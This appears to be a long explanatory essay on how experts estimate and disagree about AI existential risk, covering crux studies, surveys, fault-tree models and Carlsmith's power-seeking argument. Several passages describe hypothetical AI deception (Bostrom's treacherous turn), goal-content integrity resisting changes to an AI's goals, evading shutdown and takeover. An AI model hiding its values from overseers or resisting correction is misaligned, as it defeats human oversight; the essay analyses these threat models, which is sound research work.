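If C happens, both become more worried. A's estimate rises by ten points and B's by four, so the gap between them widens from 19 points to 25. But B's estimate has grown fivefold and A's by only half, so the ratio between them falls from 20:1 to 6:1. If C doesn't happen, the gap in points halves and the ratio barely changes. Whether A and B have converged therefore depends on whether one measures their disagreement in points or as a ratio.

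Percentage points are easier to picture, but they give very little weight to changes in B's estimate. The ratio more closely reflects how evidence changes estimates. To move from 1% to A's 20%, B would have to see evidence about 25 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. After C happens, evidence about eight times as likely would be enough to move B from 5% to A's 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale so that changes in low estimates like B's count for more.

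Under the formula, A can't expect her own estimate to fall on average, because the average of her two possible future estimates has to equal her current 20%. But she thinks C is 50% likely, so she expects B to end up at about 2.8% on average. B, who thinks C is unlikely, expects A to come down to 12% on average. So each expects the other to do most of the moving. A crux can reduce the expected gap in points only if they disagree about how likely the crux event is. If they agreed on the probability of C, the expected gap would stay at 19 points, as long as A remained more worried than B whatever happened.

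### The best cruxes, and how little they explain

The strongest crux in the project was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, a version of this question would reduce the pair's disagreement more than any other.

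Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair for whom the effect was typical, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake put catastrophe at 0.20%, and would go to 0.22% if METR found these abilities and 0.196% if it didn't. Yael started at 22.9%, and would go to 30.5% or 19.4%. A positive finding would therefore widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Blake gave a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combine into about 22%. With that weight, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, apparently because they took the 5.35% reduction they had calculated on their logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap in points.)

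On either calculation, answering one of the best questions they found is expected to remove only about a twentieth of this pair's disagreement. Most of that narrowing comes from the case where METR finds nothing and Yael becomes slightly less concerned, not from both people moving equally towards each other. The question mattered more for some other pairs. Flint, a sceptic, gave a positive finding a 1% chance, while Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%, and for them the answer would remove about 23% of the disagreement. As with A and B, the crux reduces disagreement more when two people expect different answers to it.

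The sceptics' expected changes in estimate are small partly because their estimates start so low. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of their estimate later rising above 1%, because that alone would make the present estimate higher than 0.1%. Large changes of mind are possible, but the sceptics have to think them unlikely. For example, the median sceptic gave about a 0.2% chance that AI systems would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and would go from 0.1% to 1.3% if that happened.

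The questions that mattered most to each group were about their own side. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved theirs by 2030, but the median sceptic wouldn't move. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030, which was much less informative to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating other people's changes of mind as a sign that something convincing had happened. This is reasonable, but it means that each side discounts a signal the other would find persuasive. News that alignment researchers were no less worried would push the two groups further apart, because the concerned would become slightly more worried and the sceptics wouldn't react.

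The median participant in both groups would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from some popular topics of public debate, such as whether the US economy grows by at least 4% a year until 2030 or whether the US government requires testing of AI systems before release. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, because it would require very powerful AI. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, some because it would show that people could control such AI. Four saw no difference.

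All these conditional forecasts are fragile. In ten-minute answers, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37% if AI systems killed people in two escalating events. When they spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below where they had started. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The exact ranking of the cruxes is unreliable, and many are too close together to rank at all with so few participants. There may also be better cruxes that nobody thought of. Several cruxes might have a larger effect together than any one has alone, but the project didn't ask how participants would respond if several events happened at once.

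### Closer on the next thousand years

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought AI might still need people for a long tail of important tasks, lag in physical abilities, or be too expensive or too unwelcome for wide use.

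The participants also gave probabilities for a wider group of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

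Over the full thousand years, the concerned group gives these outcomes a 40% chance and the sceptics give them 30%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about when AI will become dangerous. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because the medians of separate answers need not total 100%.)

However, the near-agreement is partly a product of the definition, which counts both extinction and survival in misery, so the two groups may have different outcomes in mind. For a large fall in well-being before 2100 through human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The groups still disagree strongly about the chance of mass death this century, including cases where some people survive. The near-agreement also rests on forecasts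 for the year 3000, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

### Different places to start

The two groups also differed in how they reason about the future in general. A concerned participant, under the pseudonym Teshi, said the difference was in which outcome they treat as the default. Sceptics tend to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned tend to list what would have to go right for it to survive.

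Multiplying the chances of several steps can produce figures like those in the study, whether the steps lead to extinction or to survival. Suppose extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance given that the ones before it have happened. The chance of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If survival instead requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is about 73%, which leaves 27% for extinction. These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians, and none of the estimates for a single step sounds extreme. The two lists of steps can't both be complete, but it isn't obvious which one leaves out more.

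The groups also looked to different precedents. The sceptics gave weight to how slowly the world usually changes and how often theories about the future turn out to be wrong. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

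Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the institute's forum summary said that this counts as a difference in worldview only if the group trusts such arguments on other subjects too, and would otherwise look like special pleading. The study can't settle this, because it asked participants only about AI. Another commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, while those who expect no break can point to the historical record. A third replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

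### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for connected beliefs in a larger group. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and said how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

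Field found two clusters of beliefs, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and that we should build very advanced AI sooner. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

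These are clusters of statements, and many experts evidently hold some of each view. In Field's results, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both, because the two shares add up to 120%. Field also built his diagram of the clusters from the statements that correlated most strongly, which makes it look tidier than the full set of answers.

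Those who knew less about AI safety were less concerned. Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, against 41% of the rest. He found a similar pattern for instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. (Field's abstract reports that only 21% of experts had heard of this idea. In his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

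Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Scepticism could just as plausibly cause the unfamiliarity, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the worry is silly. Field's data also show that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning and engineering. The same reasoning would imply that they are worried because they don't know enough engineering. Few people would accept both conclusions, and the data support neither very well.

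The correlations are also weak, and a handful of people may account for much of them. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Field's percentages are consistent with eight safety researchers among the 86 people who gave their occupation, and their average ratings are all consistent with answers from just seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship at which Field did the research. They presumably knew the terms well, and they disagreed much more strongly than everyone else with the claim that people overstate the risks. If their familiarity was two points higher than other people's on Field's five-point scale, and answers varied by a typical amount, these seven people alone would produce a correlation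 of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

Field ran one experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their views before and after. The warnings had no statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence against ignorance as the explanation, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes is very different from knowing a subject.

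The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours reading and arguing, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points, so ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for their low estimates. However, the organisers had chosen them from people who were still below 1% in the tournament, which made researchers who would have changed their minds at the first good argument less likely to be included. But ignorance doesn't seem to keep estimates low among more ordinary researchers either, since those in the AI Impacts survey who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample. Researchers could test this better by recruiting machine learning researchers who have never read the safety literature, randomly assigning half of them to spend several weeks studying it and the best replies to it, and asking both halves for their estimates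 a year later.

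## How can a dispute between two experts be written into a risk model?

The sceptics often multiply the chances of each step towards extinction. Risk analysts do this formally with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into the events that would together cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study how nuclear power plants might fail. Two experts who accept the same tree can still disagree about the probability of each event in it, and an outsider can then calculate how much each disagreement matters.

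Barrett and Baum (2016) drew such a tree for ASI, called ASI-PATH, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, but gave it no probabilities. Baum and colleagues added some in 2017, based on the published arguments of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel.

Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, made his case in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Goertzel works on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In a long reply to the book, Goertzel (2015) agrees with much of it. He accepts that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, and that an AI free to modify itself will probably lose the human-friendly goals it started with. He partly accepts that its new goals would have little to do with human values. But he doubts that this would lead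 to human extinction, and he complains that Bostrom shows that a disaster is possible and then writes as if it were likely.

### The ASI-PATH fault tree

ASI-PATH covers one kind of scenario, in which humans build a "seed AI" capable of recursive self-improvement, which leads to an ASI. The ASI gains a lead big enough for complete world domination, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and uses it to cause a major global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum leave open what counts as a catastrophe, except that losing control to an ASI does not count by itself. If an ASI permanently ruled over healthy, contented humans, that could count as a disaster under AI Impacts' survey question, which includes disempowerment, but not under ASI-PATH.

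The catastrophe requires six conditions, and each has its own probability, or parameter.

| Parameter | Condition |
|---|---|
| P1 | Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible |
| P2 | Humans create a seed AI and it starts improving itself |
| P3 | Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage |
| P4 | Humans fail to give the AI safe goals |
| P5 | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
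| P6 | Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely |

Containment means anything that stops the AI from gaining the advantage, such as limits on its self-improvement, a sealed computer, or other AIs that restrain it. One sentence in the 2017 paper defines P3 as the probability that containment works, but the calculations use the probability that it fails.

AND gates join the six conditions, which means that all of them must hold. If any one is missing, there is no catastrophe of this kind. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the product of the six:

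P = P1 × P2 × P3 × P4 × P5 × P6

This works only if each parameter is conditional on the others. P5, for example, has to be the chance that the AI fails to correct its goals when humans have already failed to give it safe ones.

The lower levels of the 2016 tree also have OR gates, where any one event is enough to cause the outcome. An attempt to give an AI safe goals can fail because the theory behind it is wrong, because programmers implement it badly, or because somebody sabotages it. If each of these had an independent 20% chance, the attempt would fail about 49% of the time. If failure required all three, it would happen less than 1% of the time. Baum and colleagues use only the top of the tree, where every gate is an AND.

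### Would humans notice bad values in time?

Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn". A weak AI whose values differ a little from human ones behaves well, because its tasks are too simple for the difference to show. As it becomes more intelligent, it realises that people would reprogram it or switch it off if it acted on its values, so it pretends to share human values until it is strong enough to take control.

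Goertzel doubts the middle stage. As Baum and colleagues present his view, an AI of middling intelligence would reveal its bad values before it learned to hide them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated and the humans watching the AI are smarter than it is. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". In his 2015 reply, Goertzel grants that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experiments on AIs below human level to find out when agents behave this way.

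This dispute affects P3. The earlier humans notice that an AI has bad values, the weaker it is and the easier it is to contain. Baum and colleagues set P3 at 0.6 if Bostrom is right and 0.5 if Goertzel is. They keep the gap small because noticing is only one part of containment. A very fast takeoff might leave no time to act on a warning, and an AI that lies clumsily could still succeed if nobody checked carefully.

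They then weight each position by how much they believe it. For P3, they give Bostrom's position a weight of 0.1 and Goertzel's 0.9. They argued that AI in 2017 could learn a task as complex as recognising faces but was nowhere near outwitting people with a web of lies. They also expected bad behaviour to appear well before skilled deception, giving people plenty of time to respond.

Goertzel himself used the point about lies for a different purpose. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that an AI with little computing power to spare will find it easier to have human values than to fake them. He compares such an AI to people who live in a foreign culture and come to sincerely adopt it. His argument is a reason to expect the AI to have good values in the first place, so it bears on P4 at least as much as on P3.

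### Could humans give an AI good values?

Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that it would be easier to build an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculate digits of pi, than one with human-like values. Baum and colleagues represent his position by the "difficulty thesis", the claim that getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is so hard that even careful attempts may fail. For Goertzel they use the "weak difficulty thesis", the claim only that human values are harder to learn than most other concepts. Under the weak thesis, an AI that can already learn complicated things might learn human values too.

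Goertzel took both terms from Kaj Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015). Sotala had earlier argued for the strong thesis, as had the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. By 2015 Sotala was no longer sure that the strong thesis was justified, and defended only the weak one. The model therefore represents Goertzel with the weak thesis, which a former advocate of Bostrom's side had fallen back on. Goertzel's own claim is more hopeful. His *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it those values through interaction while its intelligence grows towards the human level.

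Baum and colleagues set P4 at 0.9 for Bostrom and 0.4 for Goertzel, and give Bostrom's view a weight of 0.3. They again cite face recognition as a sign that human values are not hopelessly hard to learn, though they accept that values may be far harder to teach than faces.

They also argue that it may be easier to give an AI good values than to build one that can take over the world, because nearly every human has broadly acceptable values but hardly any could conquer the world. They admit that AI minds may be too different from human ones for this argument to hold, and that is a serious weakness. Humans have similar brains and grow up among other humans, so the decency of most humans is little evidence about a mind that developers build and train differently.

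### Would an AI arrive at good values by itself?

If humans fail to give an AI good values, the AI might still improve its values later. Bostrom thinks it would usually try to keep the values it has, a tendency he calls goal-content integrity. An AI that wants to count sand can expect more counting to get done if its future self still wants to count, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. Bostrom allows that an AI might sometimes change a goal, for example so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of its goals because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

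To represent Goertzel's view, Baum and colleagues use "ultimate value convergence", the idea that nearly all superintelligent minds will end up with the same values, centred on joy, growth and choice. Goertzel himself warns that such abstract values would probably be compatible with many values that people today would find abhorrent. P5 is therefore still 0.5 for Goertzel, compared with 0.95 for Bostrom.

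This time the authors give Bostrom's view a weight of 0.9. They find it plausible that AIs would generally protect their goals. They see no reason to expect AIs' values to converge, because they think an agent's values come mainly from how its mind works and what it encounters in its environment, and both could differ greatly between AIs.

Convergence is an odd choice to represent Goertzel's view. In the IEET essay he mentions it only in passing and says that his two main theses do not depend on it. His 2015 argument against Bostrom was that superintelligences that protect their goals might lose a struggle with those willing to build successors very unlike themselves, because the latter have more designs to choose from. If he is right, goals will change, but not necessarily for the better. A person could reject goal-content integrity on these grounds and still put P5 close to Bostrom's 0.95.

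Goertzel's later paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), describes stability as something designers have to achieve. He wants AGI that can upgrade itself in ways its earlier versions would not have foreseen while keeping certain critical features unchanged.

Goal-content integrity can also reduce the risk. Baum and colleagues note that people would want an AI that starts with good values to keep them. Barrett and Baum list goal stability as one of the things that human attempts to give an AI safe goals may need, so an AI that lost its good goals while improving itself would count as a failure under P4. Someone who believes strongly in goal-content integrity should therefore raise P5 but may have to lower P4. The 2017 calculation weights each parameter separately and leaves out this connection.

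### From arguments to a probability

Baum and colleagues set P1, P2 and P6 to 1 because Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute doesn't concern them. The last column below shows the weighted average of the two experts' values for each of the other three.

| | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
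| P4: humans fail to give safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P5: AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

The average for P3, for instance, is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. Multiplying down the columns gives the probability of catastrophe:

- Bostrom's arguments only: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51
- Goertzel's arguments only: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10
- The authors' weights: 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25
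- Equal weights: 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 ≈ 0.26

The model averages the two experts' estimates of each probability and then multiplies the averages, which is not the same as averaging the experts' totals. The weights used give almost the same result as equal weights, but only because favouring Goertzel on P3 and P4 lowers the total about as much as favouring Bostrom on P5 raises it.

Baum and colleagues chose all of these numbers themselves. They set the probabilities to reflect what Bostrom and Goertzel had written, and the weights to reflect their own opinion of the arguments. Goertzel commented on a draft, but that doesn't mean he accepted the 10%. In 2015 he had objected to this kind of number. Bostrom treats goal-content integrity as a case of instrumental convergence, and Goertzel replied that nobody knew enough to say even roughly what share of intelligent agents would have such intermediate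 goals. Any value for P5 depends partly on that share.

Goertzel's 10% could easily have been much lower. In the IEET essay he calls it "very likely" that an AI will adopt human values if its teachers are consistent and it has little computing power to spare. If "very likely" means 90%, then P4 is 0.1 and his total falls to 2.5%. A value of 0.4 might still be fair, since teachers may be careless and computing power may be plentiful. But Baum and colleagues chose that value for him, and they use the resulting 10% to conclude that Goertzel would seem to agree with Bostrom that ASI is a major risk.

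### Which disagreement matters most?

Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's. His P3 is 1.2 times as high, his P4 2.25 times and his P5 1.9 times, and these ratios multiply to 5.1. The dispute over whether humans can give an AI good values therefore contributes most to the gap, and the dispute over deception contributes least.

Baum and colleagues leave it to future research to test how sensitive the result is to their choices. A simple test, not in their paper, is to swap the weights on Bostrom and Goertzel for one parameter at a time while keeping the rest the same.

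| Weights swapped for | Weighted average of that parameter | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.25 |
| P3 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| P4 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| P5 | 0.545 | 0.15 |

The weight on P3 looks the most dated, because it was based on what AI could do in 2017. Someone who thinks newer models are much better at misleading their testers would put more weight on Bostrom's view. This would hardly affect the total, since swapping the weights raises it from 25% to 29%, and even complete confidence in the treacherous turn would raise it only to 30%.

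The effect is small because the two values of P3 differ by only 0.1. If containment depended almost entirely on noticing bad values early, P3 might be 0.8 if Bostrom is right and 0.2 if Goertzel is. The total would then be 13% with the original weights and 37% with the swapped ones. Anyone who dismisses evidence of deception as unimportant should first be confident that the gap is as small as 0.1.

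Such evidence could also change P4. If Goertzel expects AIs to adopt human values partly because faking them is harder, then an AI that faked them easily would be evidence against his view on both parameters. Swapping the weights for P3 and P4 together gives 40%.

P3 is probably also the easiest of the three to study now. Researchers can test today's models for deception, as Goertzel proposed, but they can't observe whether a superintelligence would keep its goals. But with the paper's numbers, P3 affects the result least.

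### What the 25% leaves out

Setting P1, P2 and P6 to 1 makes the 25% a conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds a seed AI that takes off, and nothing deters the resulting ASI. The paper treats P1 and P6 as probably close to 1, and Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage. But it puts P2 well below 1, on the grounds that nobody is certain to create a seed AI. If P2 were 0.3 and the other two stayed at 1, the total would be about 8%. Klainerman, who doubts that AI is close to recursive self-improvement, could accept every other number in the model and still arrive at a low figure for the coming decades.

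The calculation also assumes that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about each parameter. Because their weights add up to 1, no choice of weights can produce a total below 10% or above 51%. Baum and colleagues admit that both men could be wrong, and say that other positions could move the total almost anywhere between 0 and 1. A third position would need a lot of weight to move it that far. Suppose someone is sure that humans will succeed in giving AI safe goals, so that P4 is 0. If this view gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two weights shrink in proportion, the total falls only from 25% to 20%.

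The paper's estimates were made with little effort, mainly to illustrate the method, and it says that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. It considers 25% probably too high, partly because a single tiny factor makes the whole product tiny. Averaging the experts' positions weakens this effect. If Goertzel's P4 were 0.001 instead of 0.4, the weighted average would still be 0.27, because Bostrom's 0.9 keeps its weight of 0.3, and the total would only halve, to about 12%. The average is tiny only if every position with substantial weight puts that parameter near zero.

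The parameters also depend on who builds the AI and how. A team that spends years teaching its AI good values should have a lower P4 than one that rushes, so there is no single P for all projects. The paper suggests that future work should examine what happens when developers launch several ASIs. If four projects each had an independent 25% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 68%. The risks would probably not be independent, though, because the first ASI to gain a decisive advantage could stop the others.

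## What if experts disagree about the model itself?

The 2017 calculation depends on the shape of its fault tree as much as on its numbers. When six conditions must all hold, a probability of 90% for each gives a total of 53%, and 70% for each gives only 12%. When any one of three independent routes is enough, a 10% chance for each gives a total of 27%. An expert who thinks each event is likely can therefore get a much lower total than one who thinks each event is unlikely, if the first joins the events with AND and the second with OR.

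### Six premises and twelve reviewers

In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, set out a much-discussed argument of the AND kind about AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. Each of his six premises assumes the earlier ones are true. Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments and probabilities, and the table compares four of them with Carlsmith: Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress; the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace; and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

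| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Wallace | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 75% | 10% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 80% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 95% | 10% |
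| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 75% | 90% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | – | 70% |
| Overall risk by 2070, as stated | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 2% | 2% |

In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable". A year later he had raised it to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. Small changes are enough to double the total, such as multiplying each of the first five figures by 1.15.

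The twelve reviewers' totals ranged from Thorstad's one in five million to more than 77%. Half were at or below 2%, and three were at 30% or above. None of Kokotajlo's probabilities for the individual premises is more than 2.4 times Carlsmith's, but their product is 44%, over eight times Carlsmith's total. Thorstad's total is so low mostly because of his figures for two premises, the third and fifth. He was sceptical that humanity would lose power permanently, and wanted a better argument that AIs with very different goals would all seek power. If he had used Carlsmith's figures for those two premises, his total would be about 0.7%.

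Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, although his own six answers imply 44%. Reviewers were free to depart from the implied figure, and his choice to do so suggests that he didn't think the chain captured everything he was worried about.

### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Kokotajlo and Soares both raised this worry, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give 95% to something uncertain, so they choose probabilities closer to the middle of the scale, and multiplying a few of these makes almost any outcome look improbable. When estimating a later step, they may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or they may overlook other routes to the same outcome.

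*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes the report as clear and well reasoned, but Soares didn't assign a probability to each of its six premises. He gave 85% for the systems becoming feasible, 95% for something like the alignment premise, and 95% for catastrophe if both hold, which gives the 77%. He expected society to respond so incompetently that it could fail even if alignment were not very hard. He also doubted that people would get a useful warning, because he expected few systems to be capable enough to do great damage and still weak enough for people to correct.

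In reply, a defender of the chain can point out that multiplying doesn't bias anything by itself. The rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A)

is exact, and it extends to any number of steps, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. An example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that she lives in a dangerous world, where each of six steps has a 95% chance, or in a safer one, where each has a 45% chance. Her probability for any one step, taken alone, is 70%. Multiplying 70% by itself six times gives 12%. But the chance of all six is about 74% in the dangerous world and 1% in the safer one, so her actual probability of catastrophe is about 37%.

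She can get the same answer from a chain if she updates as she goes. Once the first step has happened, she has reason to think she is in the dangerous world, and her probability for the second step rises to 79%. Her probabilities for the next four steps are 86%, 90%, 93% and 94%, and the product of all six is 37%. Someone who knows the rule but still writes 70% for every step will get an answer that is too low by a factor of three.

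Careful conditioning doesn't account for routes to catastrophe that the chain of premises leaves out. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario but 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route. He noted that the premises omit cases where people deploy systems that don't look attractive to use.

Some of the premises may not be necessary conditions either. Researchers might build such systems out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. If aligned systems were easy to build, somebody might still build a misaligned one by trying something different. Removing the second and third premises while keeping Carlsmith's other figures raises his total from 5% to 16%. The 16% is probably too high, because he chose the later figures assuming that alignment is hard, and some of them should fall without that assumption. The increase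 is still larger than he could get by raising any single premise to 100%.

Models made of alternatives can mislead in the other direction. If an analyst lists twenty independent routes to disaster and gives each a cautious 5% chance, the total probability of disaster is 64%. The number of steps or routes in a model doesn't show how high the risk is, and an analyst who has tried only one way of dividing up the problem can't tell how much that choice affected the answer.

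### The same total from different beliefs

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%, but for very different reasons. Wallace thinks such systems probably won't be feasible by 2070, but that power-seeking ones would very probably do great damage if people built and used them. The engineer expects the systems to arrive, but expects feedback and early warnings to prevent great damage. If the systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's estimate would rise to nearly 20%, while the engineer's would barely change.

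Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show the same thing with a shorter model. It starts with the arrival of transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than humans. It has four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives within the chosen period
- p₂: it takes over the main decisions, whether by force or because people hand them over
- p₃: its goals are misaligned with human flourishing
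- p₄: it starts out aligned but is not corrigible, meaning that it won't correct its goals when circumstances change or its understanding improves

After a takeover there are two routes to doom, which here means human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Either the AI is misaligned from the start, or it is aligned at first and goes wrong later:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

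Growiec and Prettner chose values that roughly reproduce the published estimates of several well-known people. Three of the scenarios come out between 15% and 20%, corresponding to the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Amodei, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. The last two columns follow from the same values.

| Scenario fitted to | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Doom if AI takes over | Takeover that goes well |
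|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 65% | 11% |
| Musk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 19% | 65% |

The first two scenarios have almost the same total as the third, but most AI takeovers would be disastrous in the first two and beneficial in the third. The three also imply very different economic futures, because in the model explosive growth happens only if AI takes over.

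None of the three men has endorsed these values, and Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute them to anyone. One equation can't determine four unknowns, so infinitely many other combinations would fit each man's p(doom) equally well. Growiec and Prettner say they know of nobody who has asked experts for these four probabilities. Carlsmith's reviewers did answer similar questions, and the examples of Wallace and the engineer show that nobody could have guessed their answers from their totals.

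Experts could also dispute the model's assumptions that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over, and that a misaligned AI that takes over always brings doom. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that leaving out accidents and deliberate misuse makes their total too low. Goertzel doubts that an AI indifferent to human values would wipe people out, so he would want the model to include a probability that a misaligned AI that takes over causes doom, which would lower the total.

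### Sampling the answers instead of multiplying averages

Experts who accept the same tree may be very unsure of each number in it. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest entry also posted online under the name Froolow, Bates argued that ignoring this uncertainty makes the risk look too high. Bates took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the question of why humanity sees no aliens. For example, if a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising.

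Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where people often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey used a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed artificial general intelligence would be invented and separated out-of-control AI from deliberate misuse. A computer then picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

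Multiplying the average answers to each question had given 18.7%. In the simulation, just over half of the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more. One low answer is enough to make a product low. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and a final step at 100% multiply to about 1.3%. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

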